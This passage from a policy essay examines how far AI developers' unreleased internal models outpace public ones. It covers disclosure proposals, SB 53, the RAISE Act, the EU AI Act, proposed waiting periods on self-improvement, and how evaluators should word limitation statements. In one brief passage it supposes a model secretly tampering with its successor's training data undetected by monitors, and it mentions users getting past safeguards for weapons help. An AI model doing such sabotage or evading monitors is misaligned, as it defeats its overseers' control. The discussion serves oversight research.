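The proposed disclosure has the same problem because it also counts public models that the developer uses for research. A developer with no unreleased models could therefore report a share of 90%. The figure would be useful for estimating the gap only if it covered unreleased models alone.

Developers need to report sudden gains separately because an average score can hide them. A model could be only slightly better than its predecessor at most tasks but far better at hacking, and safeguards may keep public testers from seeing that gain even after launch.

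The table leaves out the date on which staff first used a model. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal deployment had lasted, but gave this lower priority than asking what the models do and who supervises them. That makes sense for judging safety, but for estimating the gap, the date may be the most useful fact after the scores, and the company already has it. If staff start using a model on 1 January and no public model is as good by 1 March, the delay is at least two months. By the lag formula, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the model's time horizon on 1 January was at least about 1.5 times as long as the best public model's.

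Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report new benchmark scores at each major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. At the recent pace of progress, a large change could go unreported for months if developers reported only quarterly. They also prefer a regular standalone report to a section in a system card, because developers usually publish system cards when they release a model and might not publish one for a model they never plan to release.

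Charnock and colleagues choose four priorities for companies that won't answer every question. Only one of them, a broad description of how internal models differ from public ones, concerns capabilities. The others cover monitoring, safeguards, and human review of changes to the training process. A company could therefore address all four without publishing any scores.

### Trade secrets, racing and cost

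Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret. A company that says its best internal model belongs to a new family also tells rivals, long before launch, about a new pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. As a precedent, they cite OpenAI's description of its "mini" and "nano" models as smaller, faster versions of its main ones. But OpenAI published this description when it launched those models, so it doesn't show that a company would describe a model it had not released.

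Delayed disclosure would protect most secrets but make the figures less useful. If a company collected scores every 90 days and published them 90 days later, the newest public figure could be almost six months old, and time horizons now roughly triple in that time. Researchers could still use the figures to see whether the gap was growing from year to year, but they would learn much less about the best model that exists today.

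Some facts are better disclosed in aggregate. A company could say that the share of its computing used by unreleased models had doubled since January without revealing how many chips it had. It could also combine many test scores into one index. Anthropic let METR publish such an index for its unreleased models despite heavy redactions elsewhere, which suggests that developers can accept publishing an overall score while protecting their research methods.

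The reply on racing is weaker. Charnock and colleagues accept that rivals might speed up their internal research if they learned that a company had moved much of its computing to internal use. They would give such figures only to regulators, or to outside experts who sign a nondisclosure agreement. That could prevent the race, but the public would learn nothing. They also call the risk minimal because transparency improves oversight, but a company can react to a rival's figures however well regulators do their job. A more relevant point is that rivals may find out anyway, as the leaked letter shows.

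Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Leading developers already run these benchmarks for their launches, and Charnock and colleagues expect most of the extra expense to come from setting up the first report, though they didn't study the costs in detail. Even if each test took as long as METR's, four a year would be a small burden for a company that spends billions on computing.

Readers would still have to trust the answers. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate what its internal models can do, but they think it has little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later hold it to its written statements. This is a good reason to expect few outright lies, but selective wording, such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", is harder to punish. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive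 admitting of the company's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A fixed list of questions would help with omissions, because readers could see which questions a company left blank.

### What US state laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both deal explicitly with internal use. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Kwon and Casper, who compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026, found their provisions on internal use nearly identical:

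| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish | A safety framework that covers internal use, and a report on each new frontier model before they offer it to others | The same |
| Large developers send to regulators | Confidential quarterly summaries of their risk assessments of internal use | The same |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
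| Large developers must register | No | Yes, every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | No |

Neither law requires a developer to publish scores, computing shares or dates for an unreleased model. The public framework describes how the company assesses risk, not how capable its models are. Regulators receive only summaries, without the underlying test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to check a company's claims. California officials may pass the reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

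*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an Illinois law that is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could find false or misleading statements. How much the audits help readers of public benchmarks will depend on whether they cover the abilities of unreleased models and how much the auditors can publish.

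The federal government has not filled the gap, since the classified testing under the June executive order is voluntary.

### The dispute over the EU AI Act

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service" or place it "on the market" in the EU, and Pistillo argues that a company can do either without selling anything. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use. The European Commission's guidelines also list a model used for "internal processes" as an example of one placed on the market.

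A developer could reply that its internal models are research tools. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo thinks Article 2(8) covers only work done before internal use begins. Kwon and Casper argue that a company that uses AI to develop its commercial models faster is doing product research, which Article 2(6) doesn't exempt.

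These narrow readings are more convincing, because a model that helps to build products for sale is hardly used for science alone. But the boundaries are untested, and it is also unclear when a system is in service "in the Union". A company might argue that the definition doesn't apply to a model that only its American staff can use.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models must give regulators a detailed report on each model they place on the market. They must describe how they have used the model, including to develop other models, and explain in general terms how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. These reports would be valuable evidence about the gap between internal and public models, though reporting to regulators doesn't by itself inform the public.

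For models that stay inside a company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures, along with reports of serious incidents. But they also argue that a company that builds a model into an internal system will usually have placed that model on the market in the legal sense. If so, the detailed report should be due for many internal models too. These two positions are hard to reconcile, and regulators could receive either the detailed report or little beyond the general description and incident reports.

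### Gaps that remain when the law covers internal use

Even a law that clearly covers internal use can miss a strong model. Both state laws call for developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so a company could describe months of daily use as testing.

Internal models can also change a great deal between reports. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March, the model may be much more capable. The company does not have to disclose this before its next quarterly summary if it judged each change too small to matter under its own criteria.

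Regulators also can't ask about models they don't know exist. New York's register will show which developers to watch, but not which models those developers use internally. A federal bill introduced in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request a developer's code and model weights, but they would first have to know that the developer had a model worth requesting.

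Requiring companies to report the date they first use a model internally would help with two of these problems. Officials would learn that the model existed, and the company wouldn't have to decide when its use had become extensive. Kwon and Casper discuss another simple trigger, in which the duties apply once a model's total inference computing passes a threshold. Such a threshold would be harder to evade than a rule based on the company's own description, but it might not match the actual risk.

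In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal rules that would apply directly to internal use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. In passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei says companies should assess the risks each time they begin to train or internally deploy a new frontier model. Under his proposal, the government could block internal use as well as release.

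Under these rules, regulators would no longer have to wait for a launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

### Amodei's waiting period

Disclosure would show how large the gap is, but two proposals from late 2026 could change its size. One, from Amodei, would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones.

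Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safety and security, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström, who thinks such development should stop altogether, calls the 14 days plainly inadequate.

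Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which Lifland calls generous.

The waiting period wouldn't give the public a new model any sooner, though it could slightly reduce the gap in ability by slowing progress. A company could finish the wait, use the model to develop its successor, and still not release it. Anthropic's recent decisions could have this result. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. During the pause, its staff could use a new model for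 capabilities research after two weeks, while the public would have no release date.

### Patel's public-release condition

Patel supports the waiting period but wants the model to be public throughout it. A company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Patel would apply the rule to the whole industry, partly to keep the gap from widening as forecast.

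The case of Mythos Preview shows how much the rules differ. Suppose for simplicity that its training ended on 24 February 2026, when staff got their first early version, and that Fable 5 counts as its public release on 9 June:

| Rule | Earliest date on which the model could help build its successor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 10 March |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
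| Patel's 90 days after public release | 7 September |

The first two rules would have let Anthropic use the model for this research before the public had anything comparable. Patel's rule would have given it a strong reason to launch Fable 5 sooner, because delaying the launch would also have delayed its own research.

Patel's rule would not remove the gap entirely, because a company could still keep a better model for other work, such as finding flaws in its own software. Patel also suggests that public models could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them for it during the wait. That would be sensible for security, but public testers would need a version without that safeguard to measure the ability the rule is mainly about.

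The main objection to release is misuse. Some people think the best unreleased models are already too powerful for the public, or will be within months. A determined user might get past the safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon, and monitoring might not catch it. Patel replies that a company with such unreliable safeguards shouldn't let the model build its successor either, which is much more dangerous. In Patel's view, a developer has to solve all the problems of safe public release before it can trust a model with that work.

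The reply is only partly convincing. If a company's monitors can't detect a model helping with a weapon, they may also miss one that is secretly tampering with the training data for its successor. But some dangers of public release come from the users. A model that obeys its instructions could be fairly safe with a company's own researchers and very dangerous with a criminal, so the company would need much stronger protection against malicious users for a public launch than for internal research. Delaying a release can also make it safer, for instance by giving the partners who received Mythos Preview time to fix flaws in their software first.

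The misuse objection is therefore a good reason to delay some releases but a weaker reason to keep a model private forever. Fable 5 shows that a company can offer the public most of a strong model's abilities while blocking the most dangerous ones. Patel accepts that developers should take time to build such safeguards. The remaining disagreement is whether developers may use the model to build its successor in the meantime. AdamYedidia largely agrees with Patel on this, but doubts that a trouble-free public period would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use for building its successor.

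Patel's rule would also be easier to check than Amodei's. Only the company knows when it finished training a model and when it began using it for research, so an inspector would need access to its records to check Amodei's rule. Anyone can see when the 90 days in Patel's rule began, but outsiders would still need to know when the research use began, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes developers publish that date.

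## How to state the limit in an evaluation report

Developers publish too little about their unreleased models for an outside evaluator to measure how far ahead those models are. But an evaluator who has tested only released models can still describe the test precisely enough that readers don't mistake a result about the tested models for a result about AI in general. Most of the facts needed for that description are already in the evaluator's records.

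### Eight fields

A limitation statement needs eight fields, each of which prevents a particular mistake:

| Field | What to write | Mistake it prevents | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | The exact version of each model, and how the tester reached it | Taking one old or cheap model for all of AI | Title or abstract, and chart label |
| Dates | The first and last day of testing | Taking an old result for a current one | Abstract and chart label |
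| Safeguards | Whether they were on, and how many tasks the model refused | Taking a refusal for a lack of skill | Limitations section, or the abstract if refusals changed the result |
| Tools and effort | The scaffold, tools, attempts and token cap, and whether scores were still rising at the cap | Taking the tester's budget for the model's limit | Limitations section, with the cap on the chart |
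| Untested systems | Stronger systems that probably exist, with the source and date of the evidence | Taking the best tested model for the best there is | Limitations section, with a clause in the abstract |
| Direction of error | Whether the score is probably too high or too low, and for which system | Assuming that the errors cancel out | Limitations section |
| Conclusion still supported | What the result shows despite its limits | Concluding that the test shows everything, or nothing | Abstract |
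| Recheck date | The day or event after which someone should repeat the test | Citing the result after it has expired | Limitations section, and any web page that hosts the result |

The first field needs the model's version and settings as well as the product name. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a study that used a company's model through an API without reporting either, so nobody could properly repeat it. Even if the report gives the version, the company may later update the model and withdraw that version. The test date then at least shows which period the result describes.

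An evaluator who mentions untested systems should say how strong the evidence for them is. A report on AI in mathematics could mention the unreleased version of Claude behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because anyone can check the proof. It could also mention the "far more powerful" models at Anthropic and OpenAI, but should attribute that description to anonymous employees. The evaluator should leave out a secret system if the only reason to mention it is that it could exist.

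Evaluators often need to state the direction of error separately for the tested model and the best existing system, because a score can be too high for the first and still too low for the second. A phrase such as "results may be inaccurate" omits both directions.

Readers need the recheck date to know how long they can rely on a result, though evaluators may find it the strangest field. McGregor and colleagues define a benchmark's reliability as its ability to inform real decisions in a stated context and "for a specified amount of time".

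When an evaluator reports that a system succeeded at a task, the existence of stronger untested systems doesn't weaken that finding. The evaluator can focus instead on whether the system cheated or had seen leaked answers.

### Four real statements

Kinniment and colleagues say that the evidence in METR's November 2026 update comes from tests of "public models". Many people will see this phrase, because it is in the description that web services can show when someone shares the link. The word "public" excludes unreleased models, but readers can't tell from it that stronger unreleased models exist, even though METR had published scores for some of Anthropic's two weeks earlier. The update's title refers only to "model capabilities".

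Newsroom America covered the update the day it came out, but its headline and opening paragraph left out the qualification that METR had tested public models. The headline referred to "AI gains" and the opening paragraph to "some AI capabilities". This is only one article, but it shows why evaluators should put the qualification in the title, where a journalist is more likely to keep it.

The UK institute, AISI, gives a much fuller statement in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI says it focused on frontier language models released between 2022 and October 2025 that were likely to be used in high-stakes work. A reader in December 2026 can see from this that the newest model it covers is more than a year old. AISI also tells readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

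An appendix explains that AISI sometimes had access to a model before its release, or with different safeguards from those on the public version. It also notes that the charts place each model at its first release date, although AISI tested a later version of some models from before 2025. If the later version was better, the early models look stronger than they were at release, and progress looks slower than it was. This is a good example of the direction-of-error field because it shows which result is affected and in which direction.

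AISI deliberately leaves out the models' names. Readers can't tell which scores came from a public version and which from an early version with fewer safeguards. The appendix also explains why AISI may underestimate what models can do, but doesn't estimate by how much.

A third statement covers missing scores. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, compared Indian models with leading foreign ones, using only published results from August 2026. Of the 12 organisations that the Indian government supports, ten had no standard scores in the subjects the paper covered. Agarwal and Jain write that this "does not establish the absence of model capability". A "not reported" entry in their tables may mean that the developer didn't run the test, kept the result private, left it out for strategic reasons, or considered the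 test irrelevant.

Their own data shows why the warning is necessary. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, the best Indian model scored 90.6 and the leading foreign models have no entry. Those entries are missing because MMLU is saturated and the models' developers no longer report it, not because a model like Claude Opus 5 can't answer the questions. No Indian model has a score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer reasoning test, and that gap deserves similar caution.

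A missing score is still weak evidence that a system did not do extremely well, because developers usually publicize excellent results. Where both sides have published scores, the difference can be large. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best Indian model scored 11.2 and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7, both with tools.

Agarwal and Jain's scope statement concerns Indian models, but the same limit applies to the foreign models in their comparison. They chose leading foreign models with public technical reports, so the best existing model may be further ahead of India's than the tables show.

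The fourth statement limits a conclusion about test methods. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see what those practices could establish about AI agents that help commanders. They conclude that "the documented record" does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but could support narrower claims once the methods mature, for example about a system that works only within a defined mission, with known variation between runs.

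The word "documented" is essential there. Armed forces may have classified test methods that fill some of the gaps, and a reader who overlooks the word could wrongly conclude that no such methods exist. The phrase doesn't indicate how likely that is. To handle the remaining uncertainty, Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which the evidence expires and making someone responsible for it. A test result can expire even if the developer changes nothing, because an agent that stores memories can change from one week to the next.

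### Titles, abstracts and what readers notice

An exact statement of the limit in an appendix doesn't help someone who reads only the abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

They use an invented clinical study to show how this could mislead people. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search, and report in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads both cannot tell that the finding concerns one weak model in one setup.

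The full paper often doesn't help either. Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse the full text of about a quarter of the papers:

| Information in the full text | Share of papers that give it |
|---|---|
| Test date | 18.4% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that have it | 21.2% |
| Tool use, for models that can use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.18% |

The last figure rose to 3% for papers from 2026, which is still very low. Authors can do better. In an audit by Ko and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, 96.9% of 159 papers in leading medical journals gave the model version and 50.9% gave the date.

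To show how much these settings could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor start with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, such as a weaker model, no tools and a simpler scaffold. The score falls to 9.9%. This final figure is illustrative and does not come from an experiment. Six of the nine steps are estimates, and the other three use measured scores but also change the model's version or generation.

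Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear evidence that pessimistic papers are the main problem, even though a weak model is more likely to fail. The models tested in papers with negative conclusions were about as far behind the best public model as those in papers with positive conclusions. A paper that praises AI therefore needs a limitation statement just as much as one that criticizes it.

The audit can't show whether readers notice such statements, because Gringras and Salahshoor studied what authors wrote, not what readers understood. The nearest evidence is a remark by MIT Technology Review, relayed by Newsroom America, that people often misinterpreted METR's original time-horizon chart because its measures were complex. METR had published a full explanation of its method. But the remark comes without a count, and the reason given is complex measures, not readers ignoring a warning.

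Researchers could test this directly by randomly giving people one of three versions of the same abstract. The first version draws a conclusion about "AI", the second names the models and dates and mentions untested systems, and the third matches the first but comes with a limitations section. Everyone would then estimate the chance that any existing system can do the task. If the second group gave higher estimates than the first, the statement about untested systems would have worked. If the third group answered like the first, the limitations section would be the wrong place for that information.

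### What reporting standards cover

Existing standards cover most of what an evaluator needs to say about the tested model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose 28 criteria for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A report earns a full point, half a point or no points on each criterion.

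Several criteria match the fields above. A developer has to say which versions it tested and whether any was identical to the released one. If none was, it must also estimate the difference in ability to receive the full point. It has to list the active safeguards and describe the prompts, tools and scaffold, with limits on time or tokens included for full marks. Under other criteria, it has to say what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong and how it expects performance to change in the near future.

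Two of STREAM's rules would improve almost any limitation statement. First, information counts only if it is in the report itself, so a developer can't rely on readers to find a crucial detail in another paper. Second, a developer may withhold dangerous details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. Readers then know that someone outside the company has seen the withheld evidence.

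However, none of STREAM's 28 criteria covers whether a stronger untested system exists. This omission is understandable because McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM mainly for developers reporting on a model they are about to release. An outside evaluator describing the state of AI has to add that field and a recheck date. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well.

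STREAM's first version covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from before STREAM's publication with STREAM's criteria, partly to find out which criteria are hard to meet.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for academic papers that test models. Its three core items are the exact model version, the kind of ability the claim is about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that most papers could cover all three in about 500 characters, or two sentences. Even an author who tests the best public model has to say something about unreleased ones.

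*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a more general checklist that requires evaluators to note "any limits to validity" and to quantify "uncertainty, robustness, and interpretive limits". The second requirement is more demanding because it calls for numbers, whereas an evaluator could meet the first with a vague sentence.

The most practical approach is for evaluators to describe the test with STREAM or VERSIO-AI, whichever suits the subject, and then list the untested systems and the recheck date.

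### A worked example

Suppose an evaluation team gives two public models 40 software projects that would each take a skilled programmer about 160 hours. Each model gets five attempts at every project, and neither completes any. The team writes, "AI cannot yet complete a month-long software project without human help."

A better title would be "Two public AI models completed none of 40 month-long software projects in November 2026". The abstract would name the models and add that the result does not cover unreleased ones. If the team had no private access, its limitation paragraph could read:

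> The team tested Model A 3.2 and Model B 5 through their developers' APIs from 9 to 20 November 2026. The public safeguards were on, and neither model refused a project. The models had a code editor, internet access and up to 200 million tokens per attempt. On six projects, a model was still making progress when it reached the token limit. Developer A announced on 2 November that it has a stronger unreleased model, which the team could not test. The result is therefore more likely to understate than to overstate what the best existing system can do. It suggests that each tested model would complete fewer than about 7% of similar projects under these conditions, but it does not rule out that some AI system can complete one. The team will repeat the test by 20 February 2027, or sooner if either developer releases a new leading model.

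The 7% comes from a short calculation. If a model could complete a share p of similar projects within five attempts, its chance of failing all 40 would be

(1 − p)^40

A model with a success rate p of about 0.07 has a 5% chance of failing all 40 projects. A model with a higher success rate would probably have completed at least one. The calculation assumes that the 40 projects are a fair sample of similar projects and that success on one doesn't depend on success on another.

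Evaluators need a rough forecast to set the recheck date. Suppose the better public model has a time horizon of 20 hours on this kind of work. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, public models would reach 160 hours after three doublings, or about 11 months. An unreleased model with a three-month lead would get there in about eight. But a 160-hour time horizon means success on half of projects that long, and a single success would make the team's result out of date. That could happen much earlier, so a recheck after three months is reasonable.

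Now suppose that Developer A lets the team see private results but removes some of them from the report. The team would replace the sentence about the unreleased model, and the one after it, with:

> Developer A ran its unreleased model on the same 40 projects and gave the team the records. The team did not run this model itself. The model completed at least one project. At Developer A's request, the team has left out the exact number, the token limit and the tools. The team's conclusion about Model A 3.2 and Model B 5 does not depend on the omitted evidence.

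If the records are accurate, the original sentence about what AI "cannot yet" do is false, but the new title is still true because it covers only the two public models. The team would also change the later sentence about what the result does not show, since at least one system has now completed a project.

The phrase "at least one project" gives readers a lower bound without revealing how good the model is, so the team should try hard to keep it. If Developer A refuses, the team could write only that it has seen private results and can't report whether they were better. The team should agree on that sentence with the developer before seeing the records, and use it whatever they show. Otherwise, readers could guess the result from the wording. METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions is a useful precedent for this agreement.

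For a report that touches on classified results, the replacement could be:

> A government agency has tested AI systems on similar projects and classified the results. Its unclassified summary gives no scores. The team has not seen the results and has not adjusted its conclusion for them. An outside reviewer with a security clearance has read the results and confirms that they do not contradict the team's findings about Model A 3.2 and Model B 5.

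The reviewer's statement works like the independent confirmation in STREAM. The statement covers only the two public models, so it doesn't indicate that the agency has found nothing stronger. A good unclassified summary would let the team say more.

Sometimes even the existence of a test is secret, so evaluators who know about it can't mention it. Evaluators can still state that they used only unclassified evidence, whether or not they know of such a test. If every report includes this statement, it reveals no secrets, but for the same reason it tells readers very little.

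### Boilerplate, unfalsifiable warnings and hype

Vague limitation statements can soon become boilerplate. Once every report warns that stronger systems may exist, readers will skip the warning. AISI's statement that it "may be underestimating the ceiling" of AI abilities, for example, would fit almost any evaluation. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting details specific to their own evaluation, such as that a model was still making progress on six of 40 projects when it reached 200 million tokens.

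An evaluator can test a draft paragraph by imagining it in another report. Any sentence that would still be true there probably needs a number, a name or a date. McCaslin and colleagues took a similar approach when they designed STREAM. They preferred specific questions, such as whether someone had independently reviewed the answer key, over asking developers how they made a test. Specific questions make careless answers easier to spot.

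A second objection is that nobody can refute the claim that a better system may exist somewhere. If the next public model fails the same test, someone can still say that a secret one would have passed. Evaluators can address this by giving a dated estimate instead. The team in the example could write that, with 80% confidence, the best model in existence on 20 November 2026 would complete between 1 and 12 of the 40 projects. If Developer A later releases that model, anyone with access to the projects can run it and compare the result with the estimate.

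The comparison won't be perfect, because Developer A may have trained the model further after November, which would raise its score, or added safeguards that lower it. One wrong estimate could also be bad luck. But if an evaluator publishes many such ranges, about 80% of them should contain the right number. If only half do, readers have reason to trust the next one less. For a model that never becomes public, only the developer or an evaluator with private access can make the comparison, and the report should say so.

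The hype objection is the hardest to answer. A company can benefit when independent evaluators tell the public that its secret models are better than the ones it sells. Anthropic sold shares to the public in the same month that METR published its heavily redacted assessment of the company's progress. According to Newsroom America, that assessment led to fears of full recursive self-improvement.

It also changed the views of professional forecasters. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought forward their predictions for a "superhuman AI researcher" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human ones. The group member who expected this soonest had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably happen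 in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

The forecasters used METR's published estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, repeated its range of uncertainty, and made their argument conditional on METR being right. Other people could then dispute METR's reading of the speed-up, as nostalgebraist did. Nobody can dispute an anonymous claim that a model is "far more powerful" in the same way. A critic could still reasonably worry that a report with so much hidden evidence had such an effect.

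Evaluators can further reduce the risk of hype by naming the source of every claim about an untested system and any interest the source has in it. They should also report errors that make public scores too high, since a list of only the reasons AI might be better than it looks would read like an advertisement. They shouldn't raise their own estimate just because a developer calls its next model impressive.

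Leaving unreleased models out of a report doesn't make it neutral, because a company may want those models to look strong to investors but weak to regulators. For example, an evaluator who said nothing about them would have left the understatement in Anthropic's August risk report uncorrected.
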